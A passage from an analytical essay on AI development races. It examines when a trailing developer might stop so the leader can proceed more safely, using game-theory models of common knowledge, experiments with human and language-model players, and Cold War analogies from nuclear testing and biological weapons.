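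Finally, the firms can't restart, which rules out temporary halts such as the ones OpenAI made in 2026. If firms could restart, the threat of doing so could support an earlier stop than the upper limit allows, but it could also support a longer race. Fudenberg and Koh model pacing with firms that can restart, and find that a firm can benefit from pausing unilaterally if the risk is high enough, because its rival has its own reasons to avoid a disaster.

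### How people respond to a rival's restraint

Experiments can test whether people match a rival's restraint. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each could see what the other had done in earlier rounds. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so neither player knew which round would be the last.

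The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Players also earned between 0.6 and 2.4 points a round, and unsafe development always earned them more than safe development. But at the end, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

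In a typical race of nine rounds, two players who always chose safe development would each expect 59 points. Two who always chose unsafe development would each expect about 61 points if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent, and 7 if it was 90 percent. But small lapses were tempting. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who chose unsafe development just once against a consistently safe rival would win the whole prize at a 10 percent risk of a setback and could expect 99 points. The rival would get fewer than 9.

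Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

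The results on stopping first come from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing those failures. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had done so in the previous round. The odds were roughly twice as high, so a player who would otherwise have chosen it half the time would choose it about two thirds of the time. One player's restraint therefore made the other's more likely, but far from certain, and the argument for the upper limit requires it to be certain.

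The finding in the study's title is less secure. Players who were behind tended to take more risks if both players had chosen safe development in the previous round. But this was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis, and in a simpler version, players who were ahead took slightly more risks. A follower that defers would want to know whether a leader relaxes when its lead grows, and the experiment is weak evidence that it does.

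It is also an imperfect test of a race towards catastrophe. Reckless players risked a setback only for themselves, and nobody could leave the race. Players might respond more strongly to a rival that gave up altogether, or to a danger they shared. On the other hand, they were playing for a few pounds, and a company with billions at stake may find it harder to hold back when a rival does.

### Language models in the same race

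In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game. Each model played against copies of itself and produced 60 player records, for a total of 420. Over the first five rounds, play differed far more between models than human play did between risk levels.

| Player | Share of unsafe choices, rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
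| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but it didn't play like a person. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice and measured how much the predictions relied on different facts about the game. The opponent's previous choice accounted for 48 percent of that reliance for humans, 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and 4 percent for GPT-5-nano.

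Claude Sonnet 5 looked most like the humans, at 51 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 43 percent, but for a different reason. It chose unsafe development almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its opponent was a copy that did the same, so the opponent's previous choice reflected the risk level. More generally, a cautious model that plays against itself mostly faces cautious choices, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether it would respond to a change in a rival's behaviour.

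The models' instructions affected their choices more than anything in the game did. Five of the seven models also played with instructions that described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. If companies let such models advise them on a race, or run part of it, a rival could learn more from seeing the instructions than from knowing which model a company uses.

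It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game, because Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. That model correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of questions about how a round would change the state of play and 17 percent of questions about expected payoffs. The seven models may have understood the game much better, but a model's share of unsafe choices, whether low or high, doesn't prove that it took the risk into account.

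### Nuclear tests and biological weapons

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a series of tests, while the United States was about to begin one. The United States went ahead with its tests, and the Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September.

The halt still helped persuade the others to stop. In August, an international conference of experts concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect most tests. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November. The United States detected them but chose not to respond, and for almost three years none of the three powers tested, although no treaty prohibited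 it.

The moratorium ended openly, as it had begun, when the Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing. Over the next two months it carried out dozens of tests, including the 50-megaton Tsar Bomba, the most powerful bomb ever exploded. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks, but it wasn't ready to test in the atmosphere and didn't do so until April 1962. The Air Force had disbanded its atmospheric testing unit on 16 August 1961, two weeks before the Soviet announcement.

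Breaches of the testing halt were easy to see, but preparations for them were not, and the United States was hurt by the time it needed to respond. After the 1963 treaty banned all tests except those underground, the Americans set up a programme to stay ready to test in the atmosphere again. This made their threat to restart more believable, but it also made their halt less of a commitment in the sense used here, since they kept the option to resume.

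*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the same problem to a pause in AI development, examining whether a country that catches its rival breaking the pause would restart its own development. In its illustrative example, the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if only the rival develops AI and 40 percent if both do. Restarting is still worth 1.0 to the country and waiting only 0.6, because waiting would give the rival all the strategic gains. The threat to restart is therefore credible. But if less than about two thirds of those gains were still open to the country when it discovered the breach, it would do better to wait, and a rival that foresaw this could break the pause without fearing a restart.

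Biological weapons are the less encouraging case. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced them unconditionally, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. It gave up little, since it had nuclear weapons and its military saw limited use for biological ones. In 1972, the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people.

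An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 60 people in 1979, but the Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, and Russia admitted the programme's existence in 1992. A biological weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory, whereas an atmospheric nuclear test leaves fallout that other countries can collect.

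The comparison doesn't prove that visibility made the difference. Both sides had joined the nuclear moratorium by the time it held, and it limited only testing, while both went on building bombs. Public alarm about fallout also pressed governments to stop testing, but the Soviet biologists worked in secret and faced no similar pressure. The Soviet Union might have continued the biological work even if it had expected the Americans to find out.

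However, secrecy also kept the Soviets from seeing that the United States had halted its biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later emigrated to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's announcement. They assumed that the Americans were still working on the weapons in secret, which gave the Soviets a reason to continue.

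## What has to be common knowledge before a developer defers

The Soviet reaction to Nixon's announcement showed that a promise to stop can be common knowledge even when it is not common knowledge that anyone has stopped.

The participant in the *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* who proposed deferral assumed that rivals had common knowledge but did not coordinate. Rivals rarely know that much about each other, but deferral requires them to know much less. An agreement to stop at the same time requires more knowledge than deferral does.

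### Knowledge about knowledge

Game theorists define common knowledge by listing the possible states of the world and asking which states each person can rule out. A person knows a fact if it is true in every state they can't rule out. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, slightly simplified, K¹(E) means everyone knows the fact E, K²(E) means everyone knows K¹(E), and so on. E is common knowledge if Kᵐ(E) holds for every m.

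Suppose two developers use the same training method, and one of them, the finder, may discover that it is dangerous. If the finder does, it sends its rival a single message, which has a 10 percent chance of getting lost. There are three possible states: the finder discovers no danger, it discovers the danger but the message is lost, or it discovers the danger and the message arrives.

| Actual state | States the finder can't rule out | States the rival can't rule out |
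|---|---|---|
| 1. No danger, no message | 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2. Danger, message lost | 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| 3. Danger, message arrives | 2, 3 | 3 |

In state 3, both developers know about the danger. But the finder can't rule out state 2, so it doesn't know that its rival knows.

The economist Robert Aumann published a test for common knowledge in 1976. From the actual state, you can move to any state that one of the players can't rule out there, and you can repeat this from each new state as many times as you like. A fact is common knowledge only if it is true in every state you can reach. From state 3 you can reach state 2 through the finder's uncertainty, and from there state 1 through the rival's. There is no danger in state 1, so the danger isn't common knowledge in state 3.

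If the finder announces its discovery at a press conference with its rival in the room, state 2 disappears. Neither developer can then confuse danger with safety, and the danger becomes common knowledge immediately.

The philosopher David Lewis explained in 1969 how one event can produce this endless hierarchy. Everyone has to know that the event happened, be able to tell that the others know it too, and be able to infer the fact from the event. They also have to know that they share the same background information and standards of reasoning. A press conference can meet these conditions, while a private message leaves its sender unsure whether anyone has read it. But if the rival's engineers might interpret the finder's test results differently, the press conference makes the results common knowledge but not the danger.

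A public announcement can change what people do even if it tells them nothing new about the world. In an old puzzle retold in the encyclopedia, two diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own, so both already know that someone is messy. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and keeps ringing a bell until every messy diner has wiped their face. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner then realises that the other would have wiped their face if they had seen only clean faces, and concludes that their own face must be messy too. Both wipe their faces at the second ring.

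### What the follower and the leader have to know

The follower stops development first, and the leader sees this before deciding how fast to continue. Because the leader moves last, it only has to compare its own options, while the follower has to predict what the leader will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* make this point with two farmers, one of whom must decide whether to help the other with a harvest before needing help in return. Only the farmer who moves first has to know that the other is rational and understands the situation.

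The table applies this to the five things that the 2019 argument takes to be common knowledge.

| Assumption | What the follower has to know | What the leader has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Both risk levels | How dangerous the race is, and how far the leader would reduce the risk | How dangerous its own project is at different speeds |
| Who is ahead | Its own chance of finishing first | Nothing, once the follower has stopped |
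| How each side ranks the outcomes | Its own ranking, and that the leader would give up some speed to avoid catastrophe | Its own ranking |
| The stop is final | That the leader knows it is final | That the follower can't restart |
| Both sides are rational | That the leader is rational | Nothing about the follower |

None of the five has to be common knowledge. The leader doesn't need to know the follower's risk level, because a project that has ended can't cause a catastrophe. It also doesn't need to know why the follower stopped, because it gains the same amount of time whether the follower panicked or carefully compared the payoffs.

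The follower doesn't need to be certain that the leader will slow down. In the earlier example of a race with a 50 percent risk, the follower should defer if it expects the leader's risk to fall below 30 percent. When the leader will either slow down and reduce its risk to 10 percent or carry on at 50 percent, the follower should defer if it thinks the leader is more likely than not to slow down.

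The finality of the stop comes closest to needing common knowledge, since the follower has to know that the leader knows the stop is final. Finality also makes the other requirements easier to meet, so a follower that sells its computers spares both sides most of the reasoning they would otherwise need. If the follower could restart, the leader would have to predict whether it would, which would require knowing the follower's chance of winning, how it ranked the outcomes and whether it was rational. The follower would then have to know what the leader believed about these things. Each further move adds another layer. In a four-move game that the encyclopedia analyses, the player who moves first needs knowledge about the other's knowledge up to four levels deep.

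Knowing who is ahead matters more before anyone has stopped, if the developers rely on the rule that whoever is behind stops. In the race where the leader has a 60 percent chance of finishing first, even a follower that knows it is behind does better by racing if it thinks there is more than a 25 percent chance that the leader also believes itself to be behind and will stop. The rule therefore requires each developer to be fairly confident about what the other believes. The developers don't need the rule if the follower stops visibly and permanently.

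### Why many confirmations can fail

Developers that want to stop at the same time must decide without seeing what the others do. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger prove that even coordinating simultaneous choices doesn't always require common knowledge. Two players' expectations about each other form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know what the other expects. For three or more players who start from the same prior beliefs, the theorem requires the expectations to be common knowledge. The theorem doesn't explain how rivals could learn each other's expectations, and exchanging messages may not be enough.

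Rubinstein (1989) modeled this difficulty as a game in *The Electronic Mail Game*. It resembles an older puzzle about two generals who can win only by attacking together, and who communicate by messengers that the enemy may capture. In a version with two developers, the payoffs below apply if the danger is real.

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.7 |
| **Race** | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4 |

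If a developer thinks its rival will stop with probability p, stopping is worth p + 0.1(1 − p) and racing is worth 0.7p + 0.4(1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.5, so a developer should stop only if it is at least 50 percent confident that its rival will.

Suppose the danger has a 50 percent chance of being real, and a developer that stops when it isn't loses 0.3, whatever the other does. Only the finder learns whether the danger is real. If it is, the finder's computer sends a message, and from then on each computer automatically confirms every message it receives. Each message has a 10 percent chance of getting lost, so the exchange eventually ends.

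A rival that receives no message thinks there is a 91 percent chance of no danger, so it races. If a finder has discovered the danger but received no confirmation, either its message got lost, which had a 10 percent chance, or the message arrived and the confirmation got lost, which had a 9 percent chance. The probability that its message never arrived is therefore 10/19, or about 53 percent, and in that case the rival races. The finder can be at most 47 percent confident that its rival will stop. At 47 percent, stopping is worth 0.526 and racing 0.542, so the finder races.

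A rival that received the message but no reply to its confirmation makes the same calculation. There is a 53 percent chance that its confirmation got lost, which would leave the finder in the position just described, so the rival races too. The argument repeats at every step. After 17 successful messages, both developers know about the danger and know a great deal about each other's knowledge, but whichever is still waiting for a reply thinks its last message probably got lost. Each extra confirmation only adds a step to the chain of doubts that leads back to the state without danger.

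A more reliable connection doesn't help. If each message fails with probability ε, a developer waiting for a reply puts the probability that its own message was lost at 1/(2 − ε), which is more than half however small ε is. In *Faulty Communication*, the economist Stephen Morris shows that the result also holds with more realistic message timing, and for groups of more than two players who never all meet at once.

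But the automatic confirmations cause much of this problem. Suppose the finder sends one message and expects no reply. It is 90 percent confident that the message arrived, so it stops if it expects its rival to stop after receiving the message. A rival that receives the message knows that the finder has discovered the danger and will stop, so it stops too. Both therefore stop in 90 percent of dangerous cases. With confirmations, a finder that gets no reply has reason to worry that its message was lost. Its rival has to allow for that worry, and similar doubts arise at every later confirmation.

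Morris and Shin (1996) point out in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* that the problem also disappears if the players simply follow orders. Suppose both developers commit in advance, the finder to stop as soon as it discovers the danger and its rival to stop when it receives the first message. When the danger is real, this arrangement is worth 0.91 to the finder and 0.97 to its rival, while racing is worth 0.4 to each.

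A third party can also help. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players separately. Suppose an inspector sends each developer a warning that has a 10 percent chance of getting lost. A developer that receives its warning is 90 percent confident that the other has too, and can stop. Neither is certain that the other knows about the danger, but they can still do better than two developers that have exchanged 17 messages.

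### A little doubt about rationality

*Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017) reports that real people do coordinate after a few messages in experiments with similar games. Lederman imagines a general explaining to the Queen that 17 messages weren't enough to justify attacking, and finds it hard to call such caution rational. Lederman argues that the result depends on common knowledge that both players are rational. People can be rational without this common knowledge, and may then have good reason to act after a few messages.

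Suppose the rival thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the finder is trusting, meaning that it stops on discovering the danger without waiting for confirmation. After receiving one message, the rival knows the finder will stop if it is trusting or if it received the rival's confirmation. The probability that at least one of these is true is 50 percent, just enough for the rival to stop. A finder that receives a confirmation then knows that its rival will stop, and stops too. Two rational developers therefore both stop in 81 percent of dangerous cases, because each thinks the other might not be perfectly rational or might doubt that its counterpart is.

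This is the reverse of *Racing to Ruin*, where doubt about a rival's rationality makes it harder to stop because irrational firms never stop. The effect also depends on how much confidence stopping requires. In the earlier stag hunt with a 50 percent risk, a developer had to be 67 percent confident that its rival would hold back. With those payoffs, the rival would have to think there was about a 37 percent chance that the finder was trusting. That is a lot to assume about a competitor, so Lederman's solution is more convincing when stopping is only slightly too risky for a cautious player.

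### How much confidence is enough

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, developed a weaker alternative to common knowledge. It replaces certainty with a minimum level of confidence, p. A fact is common p-belief when each person's confidence in it is p or higher, each is also at least that confident that all the others have reached this level, and so on without end. When p is 100 percent, this is essentially common knowledge.

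With a single unconfirmed message, the danger is common 0.9-belief if the message arrives. The finder knows about the danger and is 90 percent confident that its rival has heard, and the rival knows this. Since stopping requires only 50 percent confidence, both can stop. In the version with confirmations, the danger never becomes common p-belief for any p of 50 percent or more, however many messages arrive.

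Morris and Shin report that in games with a finite number of players and choices, players who could coordinate with common knowledge of the game can almost always coordinate with common p-belief, provided p is close enough to 1. Self-interested players also need common p-belief to coordinate this reliably.

A long chain of private assurances may not create common p-belief. In *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (1999), Morris distinguishes common p-belief from a weaker condition, in which one player thinks a fact is likely, thinks it likely that the other thinks so, and so on, with each statement judged separately. Someone can be 90 percent confident of each of two statements but less confident that both are true. Morris constructs cases in which the weaker condition almost always holds at a high level of confidence, but the fact is never common p-belief for any p above 50 percent.

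The confidence that stopping requires depends on the payoffs:

(both race − stop alone) / [(both race − stop alone) + (both stop − race alone)]

In the email example, this threshold is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3), or 50 percent. If a more dangerous race lowered the value of racing together from 0.4 to 0.3, the threshold would fall to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3), or 40 percent. The finder is 47 percent confident that its message arrived, so it could then stop without a confirmation if it expected its rival to stop on receiving the message.

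Morris's results suggest that widespread private knowledge is nearly enough when the required confidence is below 50 percent. For example, if there is a 95 percent chance that both developers have received a warning, there is at least an 85 percent chance that this is common 0.4-belief. There is no such guarantee above 50 percent, so developers have more reason to insist on a public announcement in a race where a developer loses a lot by stopping alone.

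Coordination also becomes harder when there are many options. Morris and Shin describe a game in which players choose from a continuous range of actions, each wants to match the others, and the best action for the group depends on circumstances. If the circumstances are common knowledge, the players can always choose the best action, but if there is only common p-belief, even with p close to 1, the only equilibrium is to choose the same action whatever the circumstances. Real races differ from this game, but the result suggests that developers may find it easier to agree on a fixed speed limit than on one that changes with everyone's latest estimate of the danger.

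### When developers disagree about the risk

Developers that defer don't have to agree on the size of the danger. Suppose slowing down would lower the value of winning from 1 to 0.95 for the leader, but the leader believes it would also reduce its risk from 20 percent to 5. Hurrying is then worth 0.80 to the leader and slowing down about 0.90, so it slows down. Even if the follower believes the risk is 50 percent, it still gets some of the caution it wants.

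If the leader believes that slowing down would cut the risk only from 5 percent to 1, hurrying is worth 0.95 and slowing down about 0.94, so it hurries. The follower then gains nothing by stopping, however well founded its own fears are, because stopping helps only if the leader is worried enough to slow down. If instead the leader would slow down given the chance, but the follower sees little danger, the follower keeps racing.

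Aumann's agreement theorem seems to suggest that such disagreements shouldn't last. It applies to two people with a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. If their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence.

Suppose two developers start with a 20 percent estimate that a training method is dangerous. Each privately runs a test that gives a warning 80 percent of the time if the method is dangerous and 20 percent of the time if it is safe. One developer gets a warning and raises its estimate to 50 percent. The other gets a clean result and lowers its estimate to about 6 percent. If they honestly tell each other their estimates, each can work out the other's test result. Because the two results cancel out, both developers return to 20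 percent.

Neeman (1993), in *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, proves an approximate version of the theorem. If two such estimates are common p-belief, they can differ by at most 1 − p, half the limit that Monderer and Samet had found. For example, if two developers share a prior and one estimates 20 percent while the other estimates 5, these estimates can't be common p-belief for any p above 85 percent. Morris shows that approximate agreement needs a weaker condition than common p-belief, so two developers could nearly agree about the danger and still be unable to stop together.

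Real developers still disagree for several reasons. Their public statements may not reveal their real estimates, since a follower that hopes the leader will give way has a motive to play down its fears. They may not trust each other to interpret evidence correctly. They may also lack a common prior, because one team expects advanced systems to be controllable unless something goes wrong, while the other expects the opposite. The theorem doesn't determine which prior is right, and decades of shared evidence about ordinary software may do little to settle a disagreement about systems that nobody has built.

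Developers may also seem to disagree when they are estimating different things. The 99 and 98 percent in the 2019 example are the risk levels of two projects, each with its own speed and precautions. Two developers could agree that one project has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and the other has a 20 percent chance. The theorem applies to estimates of the same event, such as whether a method they both use is dangerous or whether a particular project will fail.

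So two companies can't share a prior and have common knowledge that each thinks its own project is probably the safer one. If both claim to be safer, at least one must be hiding its real opinion, distrusting the other's judgement or starting from a more flattering prior about itself. Flattering priors are probably common, and exchanging test results may not correct them.

### A race between two countries

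In the 2025 RAND Corporation study *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon argue that cooperation depends on common knowledge of the global risks. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. Exactly one will build AGI. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building it. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a smaller chance, w. Both countries suffer a loss c if either accelerates.

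On the scale used here, building AGI first is worth 1 and the rival's success is worth b. Accelerating raises a country's expected payoff by

g = (1/2 − w)(1 − b)

before counting the cost. If c is less than g, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater than g, it is a stag hunt, and both mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are equilibria. For example, if w is 0.3 and b is 0.4, g is 0.12. The countries can then sustain restraint in a single round only if c exceeds 0.12.

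Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c is. Under the model's assumptions, both countries bear the full cost once either accelerates, so the other loses nothing more by accelerating too. This also rules out deferral, because holding back alone doesn't make the world any safer. Abraham and colleagues consider a game of chicken implausible in their model, but acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one. In the example, if the cost were at least 0.12 higher when both accelerated, a country facing an accelerating rival would do better to hold back.

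In a version with many rounds, AGI might arrive in any round, and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because the countries have more to lose from a long race. Suppose ordinary returns are the same at either pace and c is only 0.05, which would make a single round a prisoner's dilemma. The threat of permanent acceleration can then sustain restraint as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 42 percent. If a round is the time it takes to notice that a rival has accelerated, faster detection would let restraint last until closer to the arrival of AGI.

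Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China can cooperate only if they have robust ways to establish common knowledge and verify each other's commitments. Verification is useful because a country can't punish acceleration it doesn't see. But the model can't show that common knowledge is necessary, because it assumes that both countries have complete information and the same view of the benefits and risks.

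Its payoffs suggest a weaker requirement. In the single-round stag hunt, a country does better to hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will also hold back is greater than g/c. This threshold falls as acceleration becomes more dangerous. When g is 0.12, it is 60 percent if c is 0.2, 40 percent if c is 0.3, and 10 percent if c is 1.2.

Complete knowledge can also rule out cooperation. Suppose one country puts the cost at 0.3 and the other at 0.1. The second accelerates whatever its rival does, because its estimate is below the gain of 0.12. The first might have held back if it was more than 40 percent confident that the second would too, but once it learns the second's estimate, it also accelerates.

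## Whether knowing more about a rival makes deferral easier

A follower can defer without common knowledge, but it has to know something about its rival. However, in one of the best-known models of AI races, developers often take more risks when they know more about each other's progress.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a catastrophe, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one. Losing teams cause no harm.

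Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum, µ. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so capability matters more than recklessness when µ is high. Payoffs follow the usual scale, on which the rival's safe success is worth b.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. The table gives the equilibrium safety levels for two teams, which can't exceed 1.

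| What the teams know | Safety level |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | µ/(2(1 − b)) for both teams |
| Only their own capability | Own capability/(2 − b) |
| Both capabilities | Leader's advantage in capability/(1 − b) for the leader |

As an example, let µ be 1 and b be 0.5, and give the leader a capability of 0.8 and the follower 0.6.

If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both take every precaution. A team that cut its safety level by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point. That gain is worth half a point, because losing to a safe rival is worth half as much as winning. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins would now be one point riskier, which cancels the gain.

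If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of about 0.53 and the follower 0.4. The weaker team takes fewer precautions because they matter only if it wins, and it probably won't. The leader wins, with a 47 percent risk of catastrophe.

If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk rises to 60 percent. To overtake, the follower would have to choose a level below 0.2, and winning at that level is worth no more to it than letting the leader win at 0.4. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would do better by overtaking.

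Public information has the opposite effect when the teams are far apart in capability. If the follower's capability were only 0.3, the leader could take every precaution and still win. A leader that didn't know this would run a 47 percent risk.

The next table averages the risk over all possible capabilities.

| b | µ | No capabilities known | Only own known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
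| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 0 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives. Whether public information is worse than private information depends on how much skill matters and how hostile the teams are. Public information is worse when µ is above 1 if b is 0, above about 1.67 if b is 0.5, and above about 2.47 if b is 0.8. With private information, a reckless winner is possible only if both teams have low capability, while with public information the teams only have to be close in capability. As µ rises, the first condition becomes rare faster than the second.

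Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams should sometimes keep their capabilities secret, although they note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that agreements require. In 2013 they thought that teams were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Developers that release a new model every few months know much more, so complete ignorance is hardly possible now.

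### What the follower gains by leaving

The teams in this model can't leave the race. If the follower could leave permanently and the leader knew it had, the leader would take every precaution, since doing so couldn't make it lose to a rival. With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the follower gets 0.2 by racing and would get 0.5 by leaving. Leaving wouldn't reduce its chance of winning, because in equilibrium it always loses. So the information that raises the risk from 47 to 60 percent also gives the follower a strong reason to defer.

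But the leader gets only 0.4 by racing, so it would also gain by leaving if the follower stayed, which makes this a game of chicken. If the follower's capability were 0.5 instead of 0.6, the leader would get 0.6 by racing and the follower 0.3, and only the follower would gain by leaving. In general, the leader prefers to stay once its advantage exceeds b(1 − b), which is 0.25 in this example.

When µ is 1 and b is 0.5, the leader's advantage is large enough for full safety in 25 percent of races. In another 31 percent, only the follower would gain by leaving, and in the remaining 44 percent, either team would. If the follower left whenever it alone would gain, the average risk under public information would fall from 42 to 33 percent. If a rule also determined which team left when either would gain, the risk would fall to zero, but only because a team without rivals is perfectly safe in this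 model.

A third team weakens the effect but does not remove it. If the capabilities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the risk is 80 percent while the second team races. If the second team leaves, the leader only has to stay ahead of the third, so the risk falls to 60 percent. The second team's payoff doubles from 0.1 to 0.2.

### When the better team can lose

The most capable team always wins in these equilibria, which is unrealistic for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. The chance that a developer wins is

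1/(1 + e^(−m × lead))

where the lead is the difference in scores and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 73 percent when it is 5, and 88 percent when it is 10. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

If two developers know they are level, each chooses a safety level of 2/(m(1 − b)), up to a maximum of 1. When b is 0.5, they take every precaution as long as m is at most 4, because skimping on safety is an unreliable way to win. When m is 10, they accept a 60 percent risk. But if they know that one of them is ahead by 0.5 in capability, the risk at the same m is only about 15 percent.

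Publishing capabilities can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what developers learn. In simulations with a b of 0.1 and a µ of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. As luck matters more, close rivals that know each other's capabilities quickly become more careful, while developers that know only their own adjust more slowly.

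Luck also affects the case for deferral, because it gives the follower some chance of winning. For level developers with a b of 0.5, racing is worth 0.75 when m is 4, while leaving is worth at most 0.5. When m is 10, racing is worth only 0.3, so leaving is better if the remaining developer becomes safe enough. A follower has the most to gain by deferring in close, decisive races, which are also the races in which publishing capabilities does the most harm.

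Such races are most likely late in development. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much difference extra effort would make. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent far more to finish quickly.

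So far, only the winner's precautions have affected the risk. If the loser's tests are equally dangerous and b is 0.5, developers that don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, choose up to a quarter less safety, because their rival gets some of the benefit of their precautions. A follower that leaves such a race also removes the danger from its own tests, which is another reason to defer.

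Emery-Xu and colleagues find historical examples of both effects of information. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States quickly built up its own force, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. If the Soviet Union had credibly revealed its real numbers, the Americans would have known they were ahead. By contrast, the Soviet Union was only slightly ahead in space when it launched Sputnik in October 1957, and that public demonstration started the space race.

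These cases are better evidence about speed than about safety, since building more missiles doesn't necessarily mean building them carelessly. The Manhattan Project is closer to the problem of deferral. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. But the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany was clearly losing the war, so better information about the rival might not have stopped it.

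### Capability, risk and stopping

The apparent conflict comes partly from treating all information about a rival as the same. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. vary only what developers know about capability. In their models, every developer already knows how precautions affect risk and how the other side values each outcome. Their results therefore give no reason to hide how dangerous a project is or whether it has stopped.

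A follower benefits from knowing how the leader would respond to deferral. Suppose again that the follower has a 40 percent chance of finishing first, b is 0.5, and the race carries a 50 percent risk. If the leader is equally likely to respond by cutting its risk to 10 percent or by leaving it at 50, stopping and racing are both worth 0.35 to the follower. If the follower could find out first which the leader would do, it would stop for a careful leader and race against a careless one, for an average of 0.40. The overall risk would then be 30 percent, compared with 50 if the follower raced in either case. The information can't increase the danger in this example, because a careless leader is just as dangerous whether or not the follower stops.

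Information about the race itself favors deferral less consistently, because a follower that learns the risk is low may have good reason to keep going.

Learning sooner that a rival has stopped or sped up usually makes deferral easier, except within a narrow range of trust levels. But inspectors who confirm a stop may have to see how far the project got. If the project could restart, that information might worry the other side more than the stop reassures them.

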